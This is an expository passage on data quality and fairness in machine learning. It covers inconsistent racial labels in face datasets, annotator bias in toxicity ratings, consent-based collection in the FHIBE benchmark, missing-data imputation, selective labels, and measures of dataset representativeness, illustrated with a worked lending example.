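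Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial categories mean the same thing in four face datasets. They trained a classifier on each dataset to predict the racial label, assuming it would learn whatever rules the annotators had followed, and then ran it on the other three. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90.3% of the labels on held-out BFW faces, but an average of only 72.2% on the other three datasets. The drop was smaller for the FairFace classifier, from 85.7% to 81.0%.

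Such a drop could mean that the annotators followed different rules, or that the datasets contain different faces. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. On average, the three classifiers from one dataset agreed with each other slightly more than the four classifiers trained on the full datasets did, despite having much less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules conflict. They may be right, but the three parts of a dataset also share a source and a style of photograph, so classifiers trained on them would probably make similar mistakes on unfamiliar faces even if every dataset used the same labelling rules.

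They also collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category, and measured how much the four classifiers agreed on a label. The measure, Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
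| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Khan and Fu infer that the categories are partly stereotypes that fit some members of a group and leave others out. The samples are tiny, but the gaps are large. An audit that reports accuracy for "Asian" faces could reflect accuracy for Koreans much better than for Filipinos.

### Annotators and their instructions

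A label can depend on who assigns it, even when everyone uses the same categories. Toxicity classifiers, which help websites find abusive posts, learn from posts that annotators have rated. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then asked them about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing and five were in African American English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers often flag by mistake.

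The more strongly annotators endorsed racist beliefs on an established questionnaire, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). Annotators who endorsed racist beliefs and those who were conservative were both more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The annotators' race made less difference to their ratings of the anti-Black posts, with Black annotators giving an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59.

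In a second study, which was closer to how developers build toxicity datasets, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but Sap and colleagues report no significant association with politics, gender or race for these posts. *Who and What?* (2026) also casts doubt on whether demographics explain ratings. The only two annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of its data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. This is close to circular, since people who want a post removed will usually call it toxic. Still, both studies suggest that recruiting a balanced mix of annotators by race and sex is only a rough way to get a range of judgments.

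Many datasets have an even less varied group of annotators. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 16 annotators for its toxicity dataset were men from one country with training in machine learning, and that most were not native English speakers. *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers six languages, gives more detail, listing each annotator's job or degree and whether they had ever been targeted by toxic language. Most of the 17 were students, and two reported extensive experience as a target.

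Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their own opinions. Dataset builders can instead give annotators a definition of toxicity to apply, although earlier research found a lot of disagreement with that approach too. Annotators rarely make this choice. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Ziems, Zhao and colleagues note that project managers or clients often decide which values the labels should express.

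### When annotators disagree

Most builders of toxicity datasets average the ratings or take a majority vote to give each post a single label, which hides a great deal of disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement in two existing datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.24 on the harmfulness of chatbot conversations and 0.27 on the toxicity of social media comments.

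Majority voting also gives small groups very little influence. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, 13% of the annotators were Black. If a developer drew three annotators at random for each post from a large pool with the same share, 66% of posts would have no Black annotator (0.87³), and fewer than 5% would have a Black majority. If all the Black annotators disagreed with everyone else about a post, they would almost always be outvoted, even when the post was about Black people.

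Sap and colleagues found a similar bias in PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of annotators with strong racist beliefs than to those of other annotators. The comparison doesn't show why, but one plausible explanation is that its training labels were averaged over an unrepresentative pool of annotators.

A developer could keep every rating instead of one label per post, but a website still has to remove a post or leave it up, so this mostly leaves the decision to whoever uses the data. A developer could also give more weight to the people whom the posts target, which requires finding enough of them. *ModelCitizens* (2025) started from a collection of posts about 13 groups and kept eight that were likely to face abuse in North America and had plenty of members on the platform where it recruited annotators. This left groups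 that were hard to recruit out of the annotator pool, making its coverage incomplete.

### Release and documentation

Dataset builders also decide what to publish. Yang and colleagues had crowd workers label the gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet's remaining categories, but thought it wrong to publish such labels for individual photographs. They planned a website that would return images in whatever demographic mix a user requested.

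Withdrawing a dataset is much harder than releasing it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took it down after Birhane and Prabhu published an audit. But withdrawn datasets often continue to circulate in derivative forms, as Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) note in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*.

Papers that introduce computer vision datasets tend to emphasise efficient collection, wide applicability and impartial labels over care for the people in the images, the setting the data came from and the annotators' own points of view. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets of images of people that researchers have used to test for fairness. Only four mentioned obtaining consent from the people shown, and only one gave the cost of collecting the data. Their creators had withdrawn seven of the datasets, usually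 without explaining why.

### Neutrality and purpose

*Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying datasets through their history: who created them, under what conditions, and whose values influenced the choice of data. Some critics go further and conclude that no dataset can be neutral.

Before anyone can count or sample, they have to decide which things to treat as the same. Recording a Korean and a Filipino as "Asian" treats them as interchangeable, and a lender may do the same with a late instalment and a bankruptcy by recording both as "default". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that we can't learn about the world without such equivalences, but that they are approximate, depend on values and are sometimes contested. Collecting more data doesn't remove the need for judgment,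 because no sample can match a population on every variable at once, so someone has to choose which variables matter.

Once the builders of a dataset have stated its purpose, other people can test some of their choices against it. If the purpose is to recognise what a photograph shows, "trumpeter" is a better category than "philanthropist". If it is to protect Black users from abuse, labels that follow the judgment of people with racist beliefs are bad labels. Khan and Fu provide a less political example. BFW has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people, while LAOFIW has 9,906 photographs, nearly all of different people. The LAOFIW classifier averaged 76.5% correct on the other datasets, compared with 72.2% for the BFW classifier. Khan and Fu conclude that the number of individuals matters much more than the number of images, though a comparison of four datasets can't establish this firmly.

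This reply is weak because it takes the dataset's purpose for granted. An experiment can't determine whether a toxicity filter should follow the judgment of the average user or of the people the abuse targets. A dataset may also serve its purpose very well even though the people in it would have refused to be included.

### Inclusion without consent

If a system makes more errors on people who are scarce in its training data, as some face recognition systems have, an obvious remedy is to collect more data about them. Critics object that this can increase surveillance of groups that are already watched too much. A more accurate system may also make them easier to track. Xiang and colleagues call this concern "hypervisibility".

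Both sides have a point, and much depends on how the system will be used. Better coverage would help someone whose phone fails to recognise her face, but not a protester whom the police want to identify. Even with police cameras, it could help a person the system would otherwise mistake for a suspect.

Some of the best-known attempts to make face recognition fairer used photographs of people who had not agreed to take part. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from YFCC-100M, a collection of Flickr images. The photographers had allowed re-use under Creative Commons licences, but IBM had not asked the people in the pictures. Xiang and colleagues write that many developers mistakenly think such a licence resolves privacy concerns. FairFace also draws on YFCC-100M. RFW draws on MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people,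 which Microsoft gathered from the web and withdrew in 2019.

If developers stop using such datasets, they have less to test their systems on. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes an "ethics nihilism" in which developers do not check for bias because they have no responsible way to do so. Sony AI has a stake in this claim because the article introduces the company's own alternative.

### A benchmark built on consent

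That alternative is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI described in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Its purpose is to evaluate the fairness and robustness of computer vision systems, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* by Hutiri and Hoag (2025). A test set can be much smaller than a training set, which makes it more practical to get consent.

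Everyone in the images who could be asked signed a consent form that followed European data protection law. Xiang and colleagues used a generative model to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked each image by hand. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has committed to replacing withdrawn images as far as possible. To ensure that they understood the forms, participants had to answer at least two of three English questions correctly, which excludes people who don't know English.

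The companies that collected the images had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the images was 12 times that minimum. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin colour, so annotators did not have to guess them from a photograph. Xiang and colleagues asked for ancestry because it is more stable across countries than racial categories. They also asked about disability and pregnancy but publish only totals for these.

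FHIBE is designed more to cover a wide range of people than to match their shares of the population. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, but only 0.3% come from low-income countries. Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of only nine images each and a minimum of one.

Good pay gave people a reason to submit photographs of someone else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched online by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 participants and found 14 of them (3.5%). Some of the 14 may have been genuine participants who had posted their own pictures, but they were excluded to be safe. The images removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them to protect consent also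 changed the demographic makeup of the dataset.

The project collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. It kept only 10,318, so each usable image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added around $450,000. These figures exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years. At $10.75 per image, a collection as large as ImageNet would cost about $153 million before any checking.

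Consent also reduced the variety of the pictures. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which is related to the Hill number but is lower when images resemble each other. FHIBE scored 70, higher than two earlier datasets collected with consent (29 and 42) but lower than three collected without it (86 to 151). People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. This probably explains why many models did better on FHIBE than on images from the web, so good results on FHIBE may overstate how well a model performs.

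In tests of existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and outlining bodies, the groups with the worst results more often included people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, though the pattern varied between models. Three face verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's detailed labels to trace this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could fix that by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more women's faces.

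Person-detection models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on an earlier dataset called FACET. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. The smaller sample could have hidden a real difference, but the result suggests that the group a model appears to disadvantage in an audit can depend on how much of each person's body is visible in the photographs.

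## Completeness and missing data

A photograph that leaves out most of a person's body is incomplete, and so is a loan application with no income on it. Missing data are easiest to study in tables, such as a lender's records of loan applications, where anyone can count the blank cells. But counting blanks will not detect missing data that leave no blank cell.

### What can be missing

| What is missing | Example from the lender | Measure | What the measure requires |
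|---|---|---|---|
| Values | An applicant's income is blank | Share of blank cells, by column and by group | Only the table |
| Records | A branch lost some applications | Records held divided by records expected | An outside count, such as a log of applications |
| Variables | Nobody asked whether applicants pay their rent on time | No general measure | A judgment about what the task needs |
| Outcomes | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid | Share of applicants with a known outcome, by group | A record of every decision, including refusals |

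Suppose this time that income is blank for 5% of the lender's applicants from A (450 people) and 30% of those from B (300 people). If the table has ten columns and no other blanks, 750 of its 100,000 cells are empty, so it is 99.25% complete. Despite this high figure, three in ten applicants from B have no income on record, which only a breakdown by column and group would show.

Completeness would also be 99.25% if a branch had lost another 500 applications from group B before anyone typed them in, although the lender would then hold only two thirds of the group's applications. If nobody asked a question, the table has no column for it, so there are no blanks to count. Dropping the income column would raise the table's completeness to 100%. If the table contains only people who got a loan, the outcome column is full, because the people with unknown outcomes aren't in the table.

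*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses "completeness" narrowly, to mean few missing values, and lists coverage of the population separately, as "comprehensiveness". The EU's AI Act requires completeness but doesn't specify which sense applies.

Missing values can be hard to count. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job application form that selects "AL" by default, so an unanswered question looks like an answer. A real blank can mean that the value is unknown, that the applicant withheld it, or that the question didn't apply. In a US survey of high school students' parents, questions about a second caregiver had 15% more missing values for pupils from under-represented minorities, more of whom live with a single parent. Some blanks are filled in later, and *Bias Delayed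 is Bias Denied?* (2025) points out that a late entry looks the same as a missing one unless someone compares snapshots of the same records over time.

Often nobody has recorded the protected attribute, so regulators, like lenders, have to estimate it. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that in 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of race to detect disparities in car loans.

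A lender can still calculate limits on the approval gap without individual estimates. Suppose it doesn't know which applicants belong to B, but a census shows that 900 of the 1,000 applicants in the eastern district do, and that the other 100 members of B live in the west. The lender approved 300 people in the east and 5,260 in the west. At most 100 of the eastern approvals went to people from A, so B received at least 200 loans. B received at most 400, if all 300 eastern approvals went to its members and all 100 of its western members were approved. The approval gap is therefore between 17 and 40 percentage points, so B fares worse even at the lower limit. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) applies this idea more generally by combining separate incomplete datasets and computing a fairness measure for every joint distribution that fits them.

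### Why values are missing

Whether missing values do harm depends largely on why they are missing. Statisticians still classify the reasons using three categories that Donald Rubin proposed nearly 50 years ago. Let R indicate whether an applicant's income is blank, let X be everything about the applicant, including the true income, and let X_obs be the part of X that the lender has recorded.

- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(R | X) = P(R). For example, a scanner fault wipes the income from one form in twenty, whoever filled it in.
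- Data are missing at random (MAR) if P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). For example, the eastern branch uses a confusing form, so more incomes are blank there, but high and low earners in the east are equally likely to leave theirs out. The lender has recorded the district.
- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if P(R | X) ≠ P(R | X_obs). For example, people with low incomes leave the box empty, and nothing else on the form explains who did.

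Values are "missing at random" when the recorded data account for the pattern of missing values. The name is misleading, since the missing values may be heavily concentrated in one group.

The category can therefore change when the lender deletes a column. Suppose that incomes are blank for a random 5% of group A and a random 30% of group B. With group membership on record, the data are missing at random. If the lender deletes the group column to avoid discrimination, and nothing else reveals the group, the data become missing not at random, because low earners are more likely to be in B and so more likely to have a blank. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021) prove in *Fairness without Imputation* that data can be missing completely at random within each group but not in the whole population, or the reverse.

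The lender can't tell from its table whether data are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on the missing values. To find out, it would have to phone some of the people with blank entries and ask. Jeong and colleagues say that most real patterns of missing data are not at random, although much of the theory of filling in missing values assumes otherwise.

### Deleting, filling or keeping the blanks

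Many kinds of model can't process a blank cell, so developers either delete the row or impute the value, which means filling in an estimate. The simplest estimate is the average of the recorded values. Suppose that the recorded incomes average 40 (thousand a year) in A and 30 in B. The pooled average of the 8,550 recorded incomes in A and 700 in B is:

(8,550 × 40 + 700 × 30) / 9,250 = 39.2

Filling every blank with 39.2 raises B's average from 30 to 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 39.2 = 32.8, and barely changes A's. The error is entirely in the filled-in values. If chance determined who had blanks, the 300 people in B who had them appear to earn an average of 9.2 more than they do, and the 450 in A appear to earn 0.8 less.

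The pooled average is a poor estimate because 92% of the recorded incomes come from A but 40% of the blanks come from B. A better single number would be 36, the average of the missing incomes themselves, but even that is further off for B than for A. Jeong and colleagues show that when the lender uses this best single number, the difference between the groups in average squared error is:

|(p_B − p_A)(m_B − m_A)² + (V_A − V_B)|

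Here p is a group's share of the blanks, m is its average income and V is the variance of its incomes. If the variances are equal, the lender's difference is |(0.4 − 0.6) × (30 − 40)²| = 20. With the pooled average of 39.2, it is about 85. The formula shows that imputation can favour a group because that group has more of the blanks, the groups' averages differ, or one group's values are more spread out.

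| Treatment of blanks | Value used for A | Value used for B | B's average in the table | B's share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rows | None | None | 30 | 7.6% |
| Fill with the pooled average | 39.2 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 10% |
| Fill with each group's average | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10% |
| Keep "blank" as a category | "Blank" | "Blank" | 30 (recorded incomes only) | 10% |

Deleting rows removes three in ten people from B but only one in twenty from A. If the blanks are random, the lender's model becomes somewhat less precise, mostly for B. If the people with blanks are different, for example because they work for cash, the model learns nothing about them, yet the lender will still use it to assess others like them. An evaluation that also leaves them out won't reveal the problem. *Impact Of Missing Data Imputation On The Fairness And Accuracy* (2022) summarises a study by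 Zhang and Long, who found that a model can be fair on the complete rows but unfair on the whole dataset.

Filling in missing incomes with group averages keeps both groups' statistics correct but can harm individuals. If the lender requires an income of 35, everyone with a missing income passes when the pooled average is used. With group averages, all 450 of these people in A pass and all 300 in B fail, including any who earn 50. The group averages are more accurate estimates, but they lead the lender to judge people by their group. Jeong and colleagues recommend group-wise imputation only where using the group is legal and ethical.

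More elaborate methods predict each missing income from the other columns, for example by averaging the incomes of the most similar applicants. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each blank to reflect the uncertainty about the true value. But if the people in B with blanks earn 22 on average, and nothing else in the records distinguishes them, any estimate based on the recorded incomes will be too high.

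The other option is to use a model that accepts blanks. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, and at each one it can send the blanks to whichever side gives better predictions. For instance, it might separate "income up to 35, or blank" from "income above 35". The lender doesn't have to invent numbers, and the tree can use a missing value as information if that helps to predict repayment. However, a blank is also a proxy for group membership, since B makes up 10% of applicants but 40% of the blanks. If the tree learns to refuse people with blanks, it refuses 30% of B and 5% of A for that reason alone.

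Jeong and colleagues also prove that no imputation method suits every model. They construct data for which any imputation method that lets one type of model be both fair and accurate fails to do so for another type. The proof doesn't show how often this conflict arises in practice.

### Experiments on missing values

Most datasets used in fairness research have no missing values, so researchers usually delete some themselves. This lets them compare a model trained on the incomplete data with one trained on the full data, but they also choose the pattern of missing values.

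Jeong and colleagues tested decision trees that accept missing values and minimise a weighted sum of errors and unfairness. They compared these trees with three existing fairness methods, each combined with filling in missing values from the average or from similar cases. They used COMPAS, an income dataset called Adult, and the high school survey, which already had missing values (generally 6–7% more in the parent questionnaire for minority pupils). On COMPAS, their trees were more accurate than the other methods for the same gap in true positive rates between groups. On Adult, they tied with one of the combinations. On the school survey, they were more accurate when a larger gap was acceptable, but another method reduced the gap further, to about 0.01.

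Jeong and colleagues found that no single way of filling in missing values worked best with all three fairness methods, even on the same dataset. But for COMPAS and Adult, they chose the rates at which to erase values so that an ordinary model would show a clear disparity. Their results are therefore good evidence that how missing values are handled can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it usually matters.

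Arif Khan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They took seven datasets from areas such as lending, hiring and health care, put blanks in 30% of the rows, and tried 15 treatments with six types of model. This gave 29,736 combinations of data, blanks, treatment and model. They designed the blanks to be realistic. In the MAR scenario for the diabetes data, for example, family history was missing twice as often for women as for men.

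Deletion reduced accuracy, especially in small datasets. On the diabetes dataset, which covers fewer than 1,000 people, it lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that suits uneven labels) by as much as 0.1 when values were missing not at random. Its effect on fairness was less clear. Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that deletion is the worst strategy for fairness as well. Yet it improved fairness in some scenarios on a bank marketing dataset, probably because the people whose records were deleted had withheld information that would have counted against them.

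An earlier study, *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), trained decision trees on different subsets of rows and found that the trees trained on rows with missing values were less biased. It interpreted this to mean that those rows are fairer. Arif Khan and colleagues object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of a row, but they see the result as another reason to keep incomplete rows.

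When values were missing in the same pattern in the training and test data, most imputation methods produced models with about the same gap in true positive rate between groups as a model trained on the full data. This held for both small gaps (about 0.01 for heart disease) and large ones (about 0.2 for bank marketing). The quality of the imputed values also had surprisingly little effect. On a German credit dataset, five methods differed widely in how evenly they reconstructed the two groups' values, but all produced models with a gap of about 0.02.

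This is consistent with the theory because the formula above is about errors in the filled values, and a model can often make up for a wrong income with other features. The groups' rates of missing data also differed less than in the lender's example, at least in the diabetes data, where the MAR rates were 20% and 10%. If income is the only useful feature and is blank six times as often in one group, there is less reason to expect the model to compensate.

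The results were much less reassuring when the pattern of blanks changed between training and testing. On the diabetes data, the gap then rose or fell with no consistent trend. One popular method fills blanks with the predictions of many decision trees. When blanks were placed at random, this method kept the gap at its full-data level if they were equally common in training and testing, and widened it if they weren't. With MAR blanks in the training data, the opposite happened. The test set had fewer than 300 people, so some of this may be noise. Still, patterns do change in practice. For example, if the lender makes income a required field in its app, the blanks will disappear and some applicants will probably make up an income.

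Jeong and colleagues also warn that the people who use a model may fill in blanks differently from those who trained it. They derive an upper limit on how much this can increase unfairness by multiplying the mismatch for each group by the share of that group with blanks. In the lender's case, 5% of A and 30% of B have blanks, so a mismatch of the same size can do six times as much damage in B.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

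So far we have assumed that the lender gave every past applicant a loan, so it knows whether each one repaid. Real lenders refuse some applicants and never learn whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a past decision determines whether an example gets a label.

In the trial described earlier, the lender was assumed to know the true outcome of all 10,000 new applicants, and its model had a true positive rate of 90% in group A and 50% in group B. In real use, the lender would see outcomes only for the people it approved, who make up 58% of A and 34% of B. Since the model approved every good payer in this data, the measured true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, hiding the real gap of 40 percentage points.

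If the lender assumes nothing about the people it refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. The true positive rate could then be anywhere from 56% to 100% for group A and from 31% to 100% for group B, so the lender can't tell which group has the lower rate.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines how to evaluate models when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, using bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, and judges may have relied on things that aren't in the data, such as how someone behaved in court. Comparing a model's predictions with the outcomes of released defendants can therefore be misleading.

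"The Selective Labels Problem" (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. One approves 900 and the other 700. The lender takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 200 the model rates riskiest. This leaves 700, the same number the strict officer approved. If 150 of these 700 defaulted, compared with 190 of the strict officer's 700, the model performed better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

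Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method requires random assignment, and it can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient officer. The second limit is serious for fairness, since the lender may most want to know what would happen if it approved more people from B.

A common alternative is reweighting. If the officers approved one in ten applicants of some type, a developer can count each of those approved ten times. This fails if the officers approved none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such cases are to be expected, because people every expert would refuse never enter the labelled data.

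Reweighting also assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded features. Suppose two applicants from B have the same recorded features, but an officer approved only the one who brought a letter from an employer. The approved applicants will then repay more often than the refused ones would have, and the data will not show this difference. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), earlier computer science methods for selective labels relied on this assumption. Without that assumption, a developer can often calculate only a range for a model's accuracy or fairness.

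### Fairness corrections on selected data

Selective labels also undermine attempts to make a model fairer. Suppose the lender adjusts its model until it approves 90% of the good payers it knows about in each group (4,374 of 4,860 in A and 270 of 300 in B). The measured gap is then zero. But if the new model still refuses everyone the old one refused, it approves 81% of all good payers in A and only 45% in B.

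In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), Kallus and Zhou use "residual unfairness" to mean the unfairness that remains after a model trained on incomplete data is adjusted to be fair. They studied records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which include outcomes only for people whom the police stopped. They adjusted one model to satisfy equal opportunity and another to satisfy equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. They then used the demographics of police precincts to estimate how each model would perform on the wider population. Both models still disadvantaged the groups that the police had stopped disproportionately. The disparities were smaller under equalized odds but remained significant, particularly for Hispanic people. These estimates assume that recorded characteristics such as race and location capture the main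 biases in whom the police stopped.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that filling in missing outcomes with a model's predictions, as one might fill in missing incomes, can make a disparity look smaller than it is. In the lender's trial, 300 of the 660 people refused in B would have repaid. If a model predicts that only 60 of them would repay, B's true positive rate appears to be 300 / (300 + 60) = 83% instead of 50%. With accurate predictions for A, the measured gap is about 7 percentage points instead of 40. An algorithm that minimises the measured gap may reduce it through such errors without treating anyone more fairly.

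Better results are possible when past decisions were partly random. In New York City, bail cases reach judges almost at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. If one judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so researchers extrapolate from the most lenient ones. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the variation between judges to correct for the missing outcomes. The resulting algorithms eliminated discrimination by the paper's measure and predicted misconduct more accurately. A lender without such variation could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This would be expensive, since in the trial 360 of the 660 people refused in B would have defaulted.

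## What representativeness means and how it is measured

Complete records are still a poor basis for a model if they come from the wrong people, or from the right people in the wrong proportions. Dataset builders who claim to have avoided these problems usually call their data "representative". Statisticians have criticized the word for decades because it has several meanings, and a dataset can meet one but not another.

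### Several meanings of one word

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published three surveys of how people used the term "representative sample" in popular writing, in science and in statistics itself. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, lists the six main uses they found:

- general acclaim for the data, offered without evidence;
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favoured some people over others;
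- a miniature of the population;
- typical or ideal cases;
- coverage of the population's variety;
- a vague term that the writer later makes precise by describing the sampling method.

Kruskal and Mosteller paraphrased the first use as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray". They found more confusion in the statistical literature than in the newspapers. They advised keeping the word only for the last use, and only for samples drawn by a known random procedure.

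Some of these meanings rule each other out. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) reports that many investigators in the late nineteenth century studied only typical people and avoided extreme cases, an approach they took from Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian statistician who introduced the idea of the "average man". In 1895 Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical bureau, proposed instead that a sample should be a miniature of the whole population, extremes included.

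A miniature can't match the population in every respect, so later statisticians defined representativeness differently. Chasalow and Levy describe how Jerzy Neyman, in 1934, applied "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. A method could then qualify even if it deliberately oversampled one group, as long as it supported sound estimates. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) argues instead that representativeness is a relation between a sample and a population, never a property of a technique. The disagreement matters in practice because a sound method can produce a lopsided sample. If the lender draws 100 of its 10,000 applicants at random, there is about a 6% chance that five or fewer will come from B, whose proportionate share is ten.

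The word is older in politics, where it has meant "standing for others" since the seventeenth century. Chasalow and Levy discuss how the political theorist Hanna Pitkin connected representativeness with likeness, the idea that a body can stand for people by resembling them. Random selection of jury pools and random sampling both follow this idea. But people have long disputed how much likeness matters in politics compared with other sources of authority, such as winning an election. The political and statistical senses are easy to confuse when someone says that a dataset should "represent" a minority. A thousand records from B may allow a model to learn about B, but they don't give anyone in B a say in how the lender uses the model.

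### Three concepts and their measures

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce the older meanings to three concepts that a developer can measure. These are reflection (matching the population's proportions), coverage (including enough of its variety) and typical examples that stand for a group. For instance, the creators of a dataset on pain treatment chose common first names to represent each combination of race and gender.

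A typical example represents a group well if the group's members are close to it, so representativeness is usually measured by the average distance between the example and the members. If half the applicants in group B earned 10 thousand a year and half earned 50 thousand, an "average" applicant earning 30 thousand would be 20 thousand away from every actual applicant and would not resemble any of them.

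To measure reflection, a developer compares two distributions. Let F(x) be the share of people whose value, such as income, is at most x. Two common distances are:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov = max over x of |F_sample(x) − F_population(x)|

Wasserstein = ∫ |F_sample(x) − F_population(x)| dx

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two curves, and it lies between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, for one variable, the Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps over the whole range. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it equals the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Suppose a typist adds an extra zero to the incomes of the richest 1% of applicants, whose true incomes average 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can't exceed 0.01, because only 1% of the incomes have changed. The Wasserstein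 distance is 0.01 × 1,800 = 18, a large error when the average income is 39.

For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give two measures of diversity. If s_i is the share of the dataset that comes from group i, its entropy is:

C = −Σ s_i ln s_i

Entropy is zero if everyone comes from one group and highest if all groups have equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy, C, gives an effective number of equally common groups, like the Hill number.

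Geometric diversity needs no groups. It treats each record as an arrow whose coordinates are the record's features, and measures the volume that the arrows span:

G = √det(DᵀD)

Here D is a table with one record in each column. Two applicants with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1. If the second applicant has the features (0.8, 0.6) instead, the area is 0.6, and if the two are identical it is 0. With more records than features, the volume is always zero, so Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use a related calculation for large datasets. The result also depends on the units of the features, so it is useful only for comparing samples of the same size from the same data. It can also miss differences that matter socially. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study in which choosing a geometrically diverse set of images did not necessarily improve the gender balance, because pictures of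 men and women can be very similar in everything else.

### A 90/10 sample and a 50/50 sample

Suppose the lender wants to check its records by hand before training on them but can check only 1,000. It could choose 900 from A and 100 from B, matching its mix of applicants, or 500 from each. Assume that incomes average 40 in A and 30 in B, and that 40% of A and 80% of B earn 35 or less, a wider gap than at any other income cutoff. Assume also that the records chosen from each group accurately reflect that group.

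| | 900 from A, 100 from B | 500 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Average income (true value 39) | 39 | 35 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for income | 0 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein distance for income | 0 | 4 |
| Entropy of group shares | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Margin of error on A's repayment rate | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Margin of error on B's repayment rate | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |

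The entropy of the 90/10 sample is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33, less than half the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The 50/50 sample reaches the maximum but fails as a reflection. At an income of 35 or less it has 60% of its people, compared with 44% of the applicants, which gives the gap of 0.16. (The Wasserstein distance equals the difference in average income because B's incomes are assumed to be lower throughout the range.)

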